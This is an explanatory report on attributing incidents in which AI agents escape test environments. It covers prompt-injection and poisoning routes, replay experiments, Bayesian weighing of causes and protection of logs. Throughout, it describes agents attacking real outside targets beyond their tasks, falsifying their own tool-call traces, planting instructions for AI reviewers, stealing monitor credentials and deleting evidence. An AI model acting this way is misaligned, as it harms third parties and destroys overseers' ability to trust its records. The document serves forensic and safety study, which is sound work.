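The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced in October that it had found unapproved edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation only "believes" the agents were OpenAI's. That caution is appropriate, particularly because the foundation's investigation focused on OpenAI's agents, so it was more likely to find them than anyone else's. It also can't rule out activity by other companies' agents.

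### How much an intruder's goal reveals

An intruder that ignores customer records and opens files about an AI test looks like an agent trying to pass the test. At Hugging Face this inference was right about the kind of culprit, even though the agents' main purpose was to understand the scorer. But a criminal might also want such files, because the solution to a hacking test may include a working attack on real software, which the criminal could use or sell.

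Trying to get money doesn't rule out a test agent either. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. A victim who saw only that part of the run would reasonably have suspected a thief.

Outsiders can also mistake one kind of test for another when they infer the agents' assignment from their methods. Ars Technica thought that the agents on the German wiki were probably taking a test of hacking ability, because they discussed attacks on the site and ways out of their sandbox, but the researchers' report describes a web research task.

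Then there is deliberate imitation. Suppose that 80 per cent of escaped test agents go for files connected with a test, and that 1 per cent of ordinary intruders do. Seeing such a target makes an escaped agent 80 times as likely, relative to an intruder, as it was before. Now suppose that one intruder in ten opens those files on purpose to look like an escaped agent. The proportion of all intruders who open them becomes

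0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

and the ratio falls from 80 to about 7. The goal is still useful evidence, but much weaker.

Nobody knows how common such imitation is. It was probably rare before July 2026, because few investigators would have suspected an escaped test agent, so posing as one had little benefit. The published accounts have since made it easier by describing the agents' names, targets and habits in detail.

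A thief who opens test files to imitate an AI agent still has to take what they came for, so investigators should look at everything the intruder took, not only the strangest item. If someone reads five test datasets and also copies an unreleased model that would be no help with the test, the datasets may be a disguise. Keeping some details out of public reports, such as internal task names or the exact form of a test's flags, also helps, because an intruder who has only read the news won't know to copy them.

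## When a person acts through the agent

An intruder who wants to pass for an AI agent can sometimes get the company's own agent to carry out the attack instead of imitating one. The trace then contains commands the agent really ran, at times that match the alarm. Although the agent ran them, the person who instigated them may never have logged in.

### Five routes to somebody else's agent

| Route | What the person does | Where the evidence may be |
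|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document, web page or message that the agent reads | The text the agent read before its first suspicious command |
| Poisoned package or tool | Publishes software with harmful code, or with harmful instructions in its description | The installed packages, and the tool descriptions given to the model |
| Poisoned training data | Plants examples that teach the model to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase | The training data, and tests of earlier versions of the model |
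| Stolen agent credential | Uses the agent's key to send it instructions or to act in its name | Login records, and actions missing from every trace |
| Insider | Gives the agent a forbidden instruction, then claims that it acted alone | The edit history of the prompt, and a list of who could change it |

A poisoned package leaves different records depending on how it works. If the package's own code makes the forbidden connection, the agent only installed it. If the agent makes the connection because it follows an instruction in the package's documentation, the command appears in the trace. Similarly, when a thief uses a stolen key directly, the resulting actions don't appear in any trace, but a thief who uses the key to start a run leaves a full trace that begins with the instruction.

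An insider may be able to misuse an agent without giving it a forbidden instruction. An engineer who knows that a model tends to leave its sandbox when a task is impossible could assign it an impossible task. Investigators who tested the agent would correctly trace the escape to the model's own tendencies. Only evidence about the engineer, such as private messages or an odd choice of task, could show that the engineer intended it.

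In August 2025, an outsider steered coding agents on a large scale. The attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. When a developer installed one, a script checked the computer for a coding agent such as Claude Code. If the script found an agent, it started it with permission checks turned off and a written instruction to list files likely to hold secrets. The script then posted what it had collected to a public page under the developer's GitHub account.

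GitHub's records would therefore have named the developer, and a trace would have shown the agent searching for secrets. Two other pieces of evidence pointed away from the developer and the agent. The instruction was in the published packages, where security researchers could read it. The attacker reworded it between versions, so an investigator would need the version that the developer had installed. On an affected computer, process lineage would also show that the package's installer had started the agent. This would identify the route of the attack but not the attacker.

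### Finding where an instruction came from

Each action a model takes depends on its context, which is the text of the prompt, its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. An investigator can take a distinctive detail, such as a web address, from the first suspicious command and search the earlier context for its first appearance.

In the 3 a.m. example, run 5127 sent its files to an outside build service. If the service's address first appears in the task prompt, investigators need to find out who wrote the prompt. If it first appears in the documentation of a public package, a stranger may have planted it. If it first appears in the agent's own reasoning, it probably came from the model's training.

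Long runs make this search harder because, when the context fills up, the software around the agent replaces older text with a summary (compaction). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that one such summary misleadingly described real people as "personas". Somebody who read only the summary might conclude that the operators had told the agent its targets were fictional. Investigators therefore need the original text as well.

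An instruction may also come from another agent. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, during tests in July 2026 one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some text only looks like an instruction. In simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues saw models treat a routine message to continue the task as permission to attack an outsider, though the sender of such a message would hardly count as the instigator.

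Even a plainly malicious instruction may have made no difference, because the agent might have done the same thing without it.

### Comparing runs and replaying them

Suppose that 2,000 runs did similar tasks in one week, and that 200 of them read a certain document from a public website. Of those 200, 40 sent files to an outside address. Of the 1,800 that didn't read it, 9 did. The effect of the document is the difference between two probabilities:

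effect = P(misbehaviour | document) − P(misbehaviour | no document)

The difference here is 0.20 − 0.005 = 0.195, or 19.5 percentage points. At the lower rate, about one of the 200 runs would have misbehaved anyway, so the document seems to account for 39 of the 40 that did.

That conclusion could still be wrong, because the runs that read the document may have differed from the others beforehand. Perhaps agents only went looking for it when they were stuck, and stuck agents are more likely to break rules. A replay deals with this problem. The team restarts the 200 runs from just before they read the document, removes it and changes nothing else. Three invented sets of results show how the answer can vary:

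| Read the document | Did not read it | Replayed without it | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 (20%) | 9 of 1,800 (0.5%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | The document |
| 40 of 200 (20%) | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 39 of 200 (19.5%) | The model, or something every run shared |
| 40 of 200 (20%) | 9 of 1,800 (0.5%) | 38 of 200 (19%) | Something that already set those 200 runs apart, such as a harder task |

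The second row shows the pattern to expect from an agent that nobody steered. The same pattern would appear if an insider had added a line to a prompt that every run received, or if somebody had poisoned the training data. The team should therefore also replay the runs with a clean prompt and with an earlier version of the model.

A single replay provides almost no evidence, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the document had nothing to do with the misbehaviour and the true rate stayed at 20 per cent, one replay without it would still be clean four times in five. Ten replays would all be clean about 11 per cent of the time, and twenty about 1 per cent. Rare misconduct requires far more replays. At a true rate of 0.5 per cent, 200 replays would all be clean 37 per cent of the time, and it would take about 600 to bring that below 5 per cent.

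The team also needs replays with the document left in. If the agent misbehaves in only 1 in 200 of them, the replays have not reproduced the original conditions, and the team can conclude very little from its good behaviour in replays without the document.

A large effect doesn't prove that the document's author was steering the agent. If the document was an old manual that happened to contain a working password, removing it would stop the misbehaviour just as removing a planted instruction would, even though its author had only been careless. The team can tell these cases apart by removing one passage at a time to see which removal stops the misbehaviour.

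### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The most detailed published replays are of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that had given Claude models live internet access. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. They later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused the code.

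UK AISI reports that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. But the testers had mistakenly made the exercise harder, because some prompts forbade the agent to use the network it needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this fault, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The fault can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

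Something in the run might also have misled the agent about its target. Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If the material it had read supported that, much of the blame would shift from the model to the test environment.

To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the run from the moment the agent was about to submit the malicious code. They corrected the misleading wording and then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer had no real connection to the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. At each of nine levels of clarification, they restarted the model 25 times and let it work for up to 50 turns each time. A simulator without internet access returned the results of the model's commands, so the replays could not harm anyone.

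With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in 25 of 25 replays, counting preparations as well as completed attacks, so their effect by the definition above was about zero. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25, an effect of 88 percentage points, although 25 replays give only a rough figure. The direct order usually worked, which is reassuring, but 3 in 25 is a high failure rate for such a plain order.

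The clarifications did change what the model said when the researchers asked it directly. With about four of them, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. So a team that only questions an agent afterwards may get a sensible answer that has little to do with how the agent behaves during a task.

There was also little sign that the material the agent read had misled it. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, review the tool results from 25 of these replays. It judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, were neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file in the project with settings for an AI coding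 assistant, but many human programmers have such files in their projects too.

These replays began with the attack already under way, so they test whether a model will stop an attack rather than whether it would start one. The difference matters because, according to XenoSpectrum's summary of the investigations, models that recognised the harm early attacked less, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. However, in separate UK AISI tests that began from a record of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Those tests involved safety research tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

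A larger experiment started earlier. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by permitted means. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
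| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in many different scenarios, a pattern close to the second row of the invented table. Models also behaved differently when given the same scenarios, which is further evidence that the model mattered. The 60 per cent figure may understate Mythos 5's tendency to misbehave, because when the model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account.

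A model that resists manipulation by outsiders may still misbehave on its own. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the security firm Gray Swan's prompt injection test. A team that knew only this result might have ruled out an outsider too quickly, or trusted the model too much when nobody was steering it.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as UK AISI's investigation, examined the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs that had affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight runs other than the most serious one, the agent expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. If one of those reviewers had followed the instructions, its owner would have found a prompt injection and would naturally have looked for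 a human attacker.

Anthropic had already used replays in September to study the separate incidents at Irregular. In this method, which Anthropic calls resampling, researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the trace, edit the evidence it sees and check whether its actions change. Anthropic found that the same kind of edit had different effects on different models of its own.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. So unclear limits on the task were part of the cause, and clearer ones would probably have helped. Mythos 5, which had uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, behaved much as it did in UK AISI's replays. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm,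 but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A record of a single run can mislead investigators. In the actual incident, the internal research model identified its target as real and stopped, but when Anthropic restarted it, it continued the attack in most of the replays. The company concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. Investigators who had only the original record could reasonably have credited the model with good judgement.

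Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may explain part of the improvement in newer models, but UK AISI can't rule out that they recognised the test and changed their behaviour because of it. UK AISI's caution seems right, since the newer models also showed more awareness of being tested.

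### When a replay gives the wrong answer

A model that recognises a replay may attack more readily than it did in the original run if it thinks the target is fake, or hold back if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45 per cent when asked afterwards.

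A model's written reasoning may not reveal all of this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which researchers examined the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate the size or direction of the change. An investigator would need that estimate to correct a replay.

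If a planted document caused the original misbehaviour, but the model recognises every replay as a test and never misbehaves, runs with and without the document will look the same. The team might then wrongly conclude that the document wasn't the cause. Low rates of misbehaviour in both groups are therefore a reason to distrust the replay, especially if the original rate was high.

The outside world also changes between a run and its replay. A web page may be gone, a package may have a new version, or another agent may have deleted its message. Saving every response solves part of the problem. But when the replayed agent issues a command that the original agent didn't, there is no saved response, so the replay system has to generate one. UK AISI's simulator did this with a language model, and each generated result gave the agent another chance to notice that something was wrong. The team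 also has to keep the exact version of the agent's model. This is easy to overlook during training, when a new version may replace it within hours.

Poisoned training data can make a replay misleading. Suppose somebody has poisoned a model's training data so that the model leaks files whenever it reads an odd phrase, and the phrase appears by chance in a harmless manual. Removing the manual stops the leak, so the test wrongly implicates the manual's author. If the trigger is instead a date or user name that the replay doesn't reproduce, the leak doesn't recur, and the replay gives no reason to suspect the manual, the prompt or the model.

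Rewording the suspect passage may expose a trigger of the first kind, because a trigger that depends on an exact phrase should stop working, while an ordinary instruction should still work. If the passage contains no instruction but a small change of wording cuts the rate from 20 per cent to almost nothing, the team should look for the culprit among the people who could add to the training data.

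## Whether the logs and the investigators' tools can be trusted

A replay starts from a saved trace, so if the trace is false, the team will replay events that didn't happen. Timelines and matches between logs also depend on accurate records. Investigators therefore need to know who could have changed each record and when they first could have done so.

### Which records a suspect could change

For an AI agent, the records below run from the easiest to alter to the hardest.

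| Record | What the agent could do to it | How it can mislead even if nobody alters it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account, when somebody questions it | Write anything | The agent may not know what it did |
| Logs on the machine it used | Edit or delete them, if it has the rights | They usually disappear with the sandbox |
| The trace, if a system outside the sandbox records it | Get false results recorded, or break into the system that stores it | Parts may be missing |
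| Logs held elsewhere, such as a firewall's | Alter them only after breaking into another system | They may identify a server but not a run |
| Another organisation's records | Alter them only after breaking in there too | They cover only what reached that organisation |

An agent can give a wrong account of its own actions without being dishonest. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that came across its own messages on the message board and didn't remember sending them, because a container reset had returned its memory to an earlier state.

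The trace is more trustworthy than the machine's logs only if something outside the sandbox records it. The agents at OpenAI could edit log files inside their own containers, and many did. These edits did not affect the traces that Wijk and colleagues read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those traces.

Records held by another organisation are usually the safest, but OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's clusters, so they might have been able to alter records there too. The timeline Schneier quotes also relies on logs from a machine the agents controlled, so it is credible mainly because Hugging Face could match those logs with its own records.

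The ranking depends on the suspect. An engineer who maintains the trace storage may find traces easier to alter than anything else in the table, so a team that suspects both an agent and an engineer needs a separate ranking for each.

### Protecting the records in advance

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. One way to make changes detectable is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

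fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Each log entry can be given a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint. The code changes completely if its input changes at all, so if somebody alters entry 40 in a log of 100, the last 61 fingerprints no longer match. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate all 61, so the team should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that the server can't write to. The storage also needs a fixed retention period, or an insider can set the logs to expire after a day, as Sharp did at Ubiquiti.

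Separate credentials limit the damage from a single stolen one. The program that sends log entries needs permission to add them, but not to delete them, and the cluster's administrator password shouldn't open the log store. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of gaining control of each of two log systems. The chance of controlling both is one in 100 if the systems are independent, but one in ten if the same password opens both. In the second case, agreement between the logs is much weaker evidence that neither was altered.

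OpenAI reports that its agents read credentials for the monitoring system's sensors at 14:43 UTC on 19 July, nearly three hours before responders began to stop the runs. It doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, or explain what they would have allowed. Some sensor credentials only let a sensor submit data, which could still permit false readings, while others might let somebody switch the sensor off. The alarm that started the investigation went off at 12:03, so the theft can't have affected it, but telemetry from after 14:43 deserves more checking.

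OpenAI's timeline also lists that workloads and storage agents had created were deleted at 17:11, which was 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The timeline doesn't specify who deleted them. If the agents did, they removed possible evidence, whatever their reason.

### Finding gaps by comparing records

Comparing two records can reveal missing evidence as well as false evidence. On their second visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the message board and looked in the traces for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the traces covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity, which nobody could have learned from the traces alone.

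OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. Wijk and colleagues estimated coverage at well over 95 per cent from a sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and the probable agent behind another six. A sample of that size can't rule out coverage of about 95 per cent.

Most of the traces also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because of a container reset. The traces had no times for individual actions either, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. An investigator with only these traces could not have matched a firewall alarm to a command with one-second precision.

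The board was also an imperfect check. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. At least 19 agents then began using digital signatures to prove who they were, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents regained administrator rights over the server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but can't rule it out.

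### The falsified traces

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 traces, or about 7 per cent, contained false records of what the agent had run or what had come back. For example, one trace shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is a different test word.

Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests like this one. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one falsification they knew about. They also looked for subtler cases and found none. A very successful falsification might leave nothing to find, but they argue that if any had happened, they would have expected to see some moderately sophisticated ones too.

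OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two statements cover different things:

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The traces OpenAI gave them | The logs its graders and monitors ultimately see |
| Cases | Agents that used the message board, almost all between 7 and 13 July | Attempts OpenAI observed in its review of training and evaluation |
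| Finding | About 7 per cent contained false tool calls | No observed attempt had an effect |

Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the reviewers read. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have used traces like theirs, and neither report resolves this. In this evaluation no scorer read the traces and OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors, so OpenAI's statement doesn't mean that a working check detected the false entries.

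The reports are easier to reconcile on changes to past entries. Many agents wanted to erase evidence that they had already seen their flag, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one succeeded. Append-only storage prevents this kind of tampering. It would not have prevented the 96 cases, in which the entries were false from the start, because it keeps whatever is written, whether true or false.

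The main danger for attribution is a false trace that clears an agent. If a firewall logs a connection and no trace contains a matching command, investigators will reasonably suspect a person, but they should first check whether the agent tampered with its tool calls. At OpenAI, the agents had to prepare for such tampering in steps that remained visible in the trace, so a trace without those steps is more trustworthy. The firewall's log also helps because it records the connection whatever the trace contains.

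### Reasoning text as evidence of intent

Investigators usually have to infer a human suspect's intent from actions such as Sharp's purchase of the VPN service, but an agent's trace may contain the decision itself. One agent at OpenAI noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is unusually direct evidence that the agent had recognised the limit and had not simply misunderstood its task.

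The agents' reasoning also helped to expose the falsified traces. The agents altered the record of their tool calls but, as far as anyone has found, not their reasoning. Some of them described the tests there and celebrated when the tests worked. OpenAI likewise found its models "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

An agent's motive can be unclear even when its reasoning is explicit. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' traces, and 21 in helping their peers. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent. The reviewers had no time to check these labels carefully. An investigator who quoted only one passage per agent could have made either of the first two motives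 seem to apply to almost every agent.

Finding no written plan to deceive is weaker evidence of a mistake than finding one is of deception. Suppose investigators think an agent is as likely to have deceived them deliberately as to have made a mistake, and that 80 per cent of deceptive agents write their plan down. If the investigators find no plan, the chance of deception falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. If only 30 per cent of deceptive agents write their plan down, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent.

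Recent tests suggest that a model's reasoning text leaves things out, though nobody knows how much. In the simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of an alignment test, but often identified the purpose when asked afterwards. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so they don't prove that the model had been considering a test during the exercise. The audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 is better evidence on this point because the auditors examined the model's internal activity as well as its words.

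Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning text, and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search would have missed any agent that didn't write its plan in that same text.

The agents may have been candid because they didn't expect the scorer to look at their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI now aims to monitor reasoning wherever a model has tools, which should catch more misconduct. If developers also penalise models in training for what their reasoning contains, the models could learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text, and investigators have a strong interest in that continuing.

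### AI models as forensic analysts

People could not have read all this evidence in time. Many of the traces ran to several million tokens, and a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

These analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked another analyst to look again, it suggested that the third might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

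Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a possible conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected any. A second analysis by a model from another developer would have been useful, though that model might share some of the same weaknesses.

Checking a sample by hand gives only limited assurance. If people had read 100 of the roughly 1,200 traces that the search didn't flag and found nothing false, about 35 of the others could still have contained falsifications. A team can also insert known examples into the material and count how many the analyst finds, but this measures the analyst's performance only on the kinds of tampering the team thought of.

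Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models hosted by their developers, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Analysis agents using this model went through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside Hugging Face's machines. The company recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

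Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters, which OpenAI removed for them. An outside victim can't count on the same help, especially before it knows whose model attacked it.

Running the model privately doesn't make its conclusions correct. Hugging Face's announcement gives no error rate for its analysts. Attack logs also contain text the attacker wrote, which could include a prompt injection aimed at a model that reads them. OpenAI found that its agents had printed text designed to mislead automated graders, and the same approach might work on a forensic model. The model should therefore be unable to change the evidence, and a person should check its important claims against the original records.

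### How independent the outside review was

METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of its computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. The reviewers state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI had investigated.

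Critics argue that the investigation was not truly independent, because the reviewers need OpenAI's goodwill to gain access to the next incident. The reviewers stand by their findings but partly concede the point. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

The arrangement was at least more open than the earlier one under which METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain an open-weight model for dangerous uses. For that review, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

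The critics are right about the incentive, but Wijk and colleagues don't appear to have been beholden to OpenAI. They showed that its first selection of traces was badly incomplete, obtained a better one, and published the falsifications they found in it. The restricted dates are a more serious problem for anyone relying on the 7 per cent figure. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so it excludes 19 July, when the agents had the most control over OpenAI's systems and the best opportunity to tamper with its logs.

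## Weighing the explanations and acting before the answer is certain

The outside reviewers at OpenAI had six days and more than a thousand traces, but a responder who gets an alarm at 3 a.m. may have half an hour and a few log entries. The evidence at that point usually fits several explanations, so the responder needs a way to compare them and to choose what to do in the meantime.

### Comparing all the explanations at once

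Analysts often settle on the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, warns against this, because most of the same evidence would support other answers too. His remedy, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, has eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, with help from people who see the problem differently.
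2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a table and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.
4. Reword or add explanations, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Rank the explanations by the evidence against them.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the unlikely ones.
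8. Name future observations that would change the judgement.

Suppose a firewall raises a dozen alarms in one night about data leaving a training server. A plus means the evidence fits the explanation, and minuses mean it fits badly or very badly.

| Evidence | Agent, unprompted | Configuration fault | Outside attacker | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data left in encrypted form | + | + | + | + |
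| The alarms match an agent's tool calls | + | − | − | − |
| The data went to an address that criminals are known to use | − | −− | + | + |

The first row is useless for telling the explanations apart, because nearly all modern traffic is encrypted. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The other two rows count against a configuration fault but leave the agent, the outsider and the insider tied, with one minus each.

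An explanation with no supporting evidence stays on the list until something contradicts it. Heuer makes this point about deception, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. The same applies in a cluster, where an engineer may have hidden a theft behind an agent's activity.

The absence of evidence for an explanation counts against it only if someone would have noticed that evidence. Anthropic had real-time monitoring during the tests at Irregular, but Calcalist reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it unconfigured for that kind of incident. The UK AI Security Institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring of its exercise, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In both cases, the lack of alerts was almost no evidence that the agents were behaving properly.

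The US intelligence community's 2018 guide to cyber attribution groups the evidence to collect into tradecraft (an attacker's habits), infrastructure, malware, intent and reports from outside sources. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* has a similar list that adds the victim and identity artifacts. These lists are for telling one group of people from another, so they need some adaptation for AI agents. A hacking group's habits can identify it over several years, but an agent's habits belong to a model and may change with the next training update.

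*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's own journal, criticises Heuer for teaching mental tricks against bias without explaining what justifies a conclusion. The three-way tie in the table shows why that matters. Heuer admits that counting minuses gives only a rough ranking, and he suggests instead filling each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. Bayes's rule gives a way to combine those probabilities.

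### The same alarm with numbers

The rule starts from a prior, which is the probability of each cause before anyone looks at the evidence:

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

P(evidence) is the sum of the numerator over all the causes, so the results add up to 100 per cent. All the figures here are invented.

| Cause | Prior | Chance that alarms match tool calls | After the match | Chance of a criminal address | After both clues |
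|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, unprompted | 50% | 0.9 | 85% | 0.05 | 66% |
| Configuration fault | 30% | 0.2 | 11% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Outside attacker | 15% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.6 | 26% |
| Insider | 5% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.4 | 6% |

For the match with tool calls, the agent's product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The other three products are 0.06, 0.015 and 0.005, so the total is 0.53 and the agent's share is 0.45 / 0.53, or 85 per cent. The likelihood for a configuration fault is 0.2 because a faulty reporting program might run whenever an agent's code crashes. The team then uses the new percentages as priors and repeats the calculation for the criminal address.

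The address is 12 times as likely if an outsider is responsible as if an agent is, but the agent remains the leading explanation. The prior odds favoured the agent over an outsider by 50 to 15, and the match with tool calls favoured it by nine to one. If the team had started by considering the two equally likely, the outsider would now lead by four to three. The answer therefore depends heavily on the prior, and a team that can't defend its prior should calculate the result with several different ones.

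The team should write down the chances in the table before it sees the evidence. Otherwise it can adjust them to suit the explanation it already favours, as the FBI did when it treated Kelley's passing a lie-detector test as a sign of guilt.

### Mixed causes and repeated clues

The calculation is valid only if exactly one of the listed causes is true, but real incidents often have more than one. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts blamed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on preventable weaknesses in the test environments, but in each case an agent also did something that nobody had asked for. "Configuration fault" therefore has to mean a fault that no agent or person exploited, and each plausible combination of causes needs its own row.

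Suppose the team moves five points from the agent's prior to a new explanation, in which an outsider steers the agent with planted text. Under this explanation, the agent runs the commands, so the chance of a match with its tool calls is 0.9. The outsider chose the destination, so the chance of a criminal address is 0.6.

| Cause | Prior | After both clues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, unprompted | 45% | 34% |
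| Configuration fault | 30% | 1% |
| Outside attacker alone | 15% | 15% |
| Insider | 5% | 3% |
| Outsider acting through the agent | 5% | 46% |

The combination is now the most likely explanation, although it started at 5 per cent, because it is the only one that explains both clues well. Without that row, the team would have been fairly confident that the agent had acted unprompted, and might never have checked what it had read. Heuer thinks that more than seven explanations become unmanageable, so a team can add just the combinations that would change what it does, and keep a small share of the probability for "something else".

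A different mistake is to count one clue twice. Suppose that a second security firm also lists the address as criminal. If the team multiplies by the same four numbers again in the first calculation, the agent falls from 66 to 15 per cent and the outsider rises from 26 to 74. But the second firm may simply have copied the first firm's list, in which case its entry adds nothing. The correct number for a second clue is its probability given both the cause and the first clue:

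P(A and B | cause) = P(A | cause) × P(B | cause and A)

If the second list always copies the first, the last term is 1 for every cause, and the percentages do not change. News reports that rely on the same company statement have this problem, and so do two security alerts generated from one log entry.

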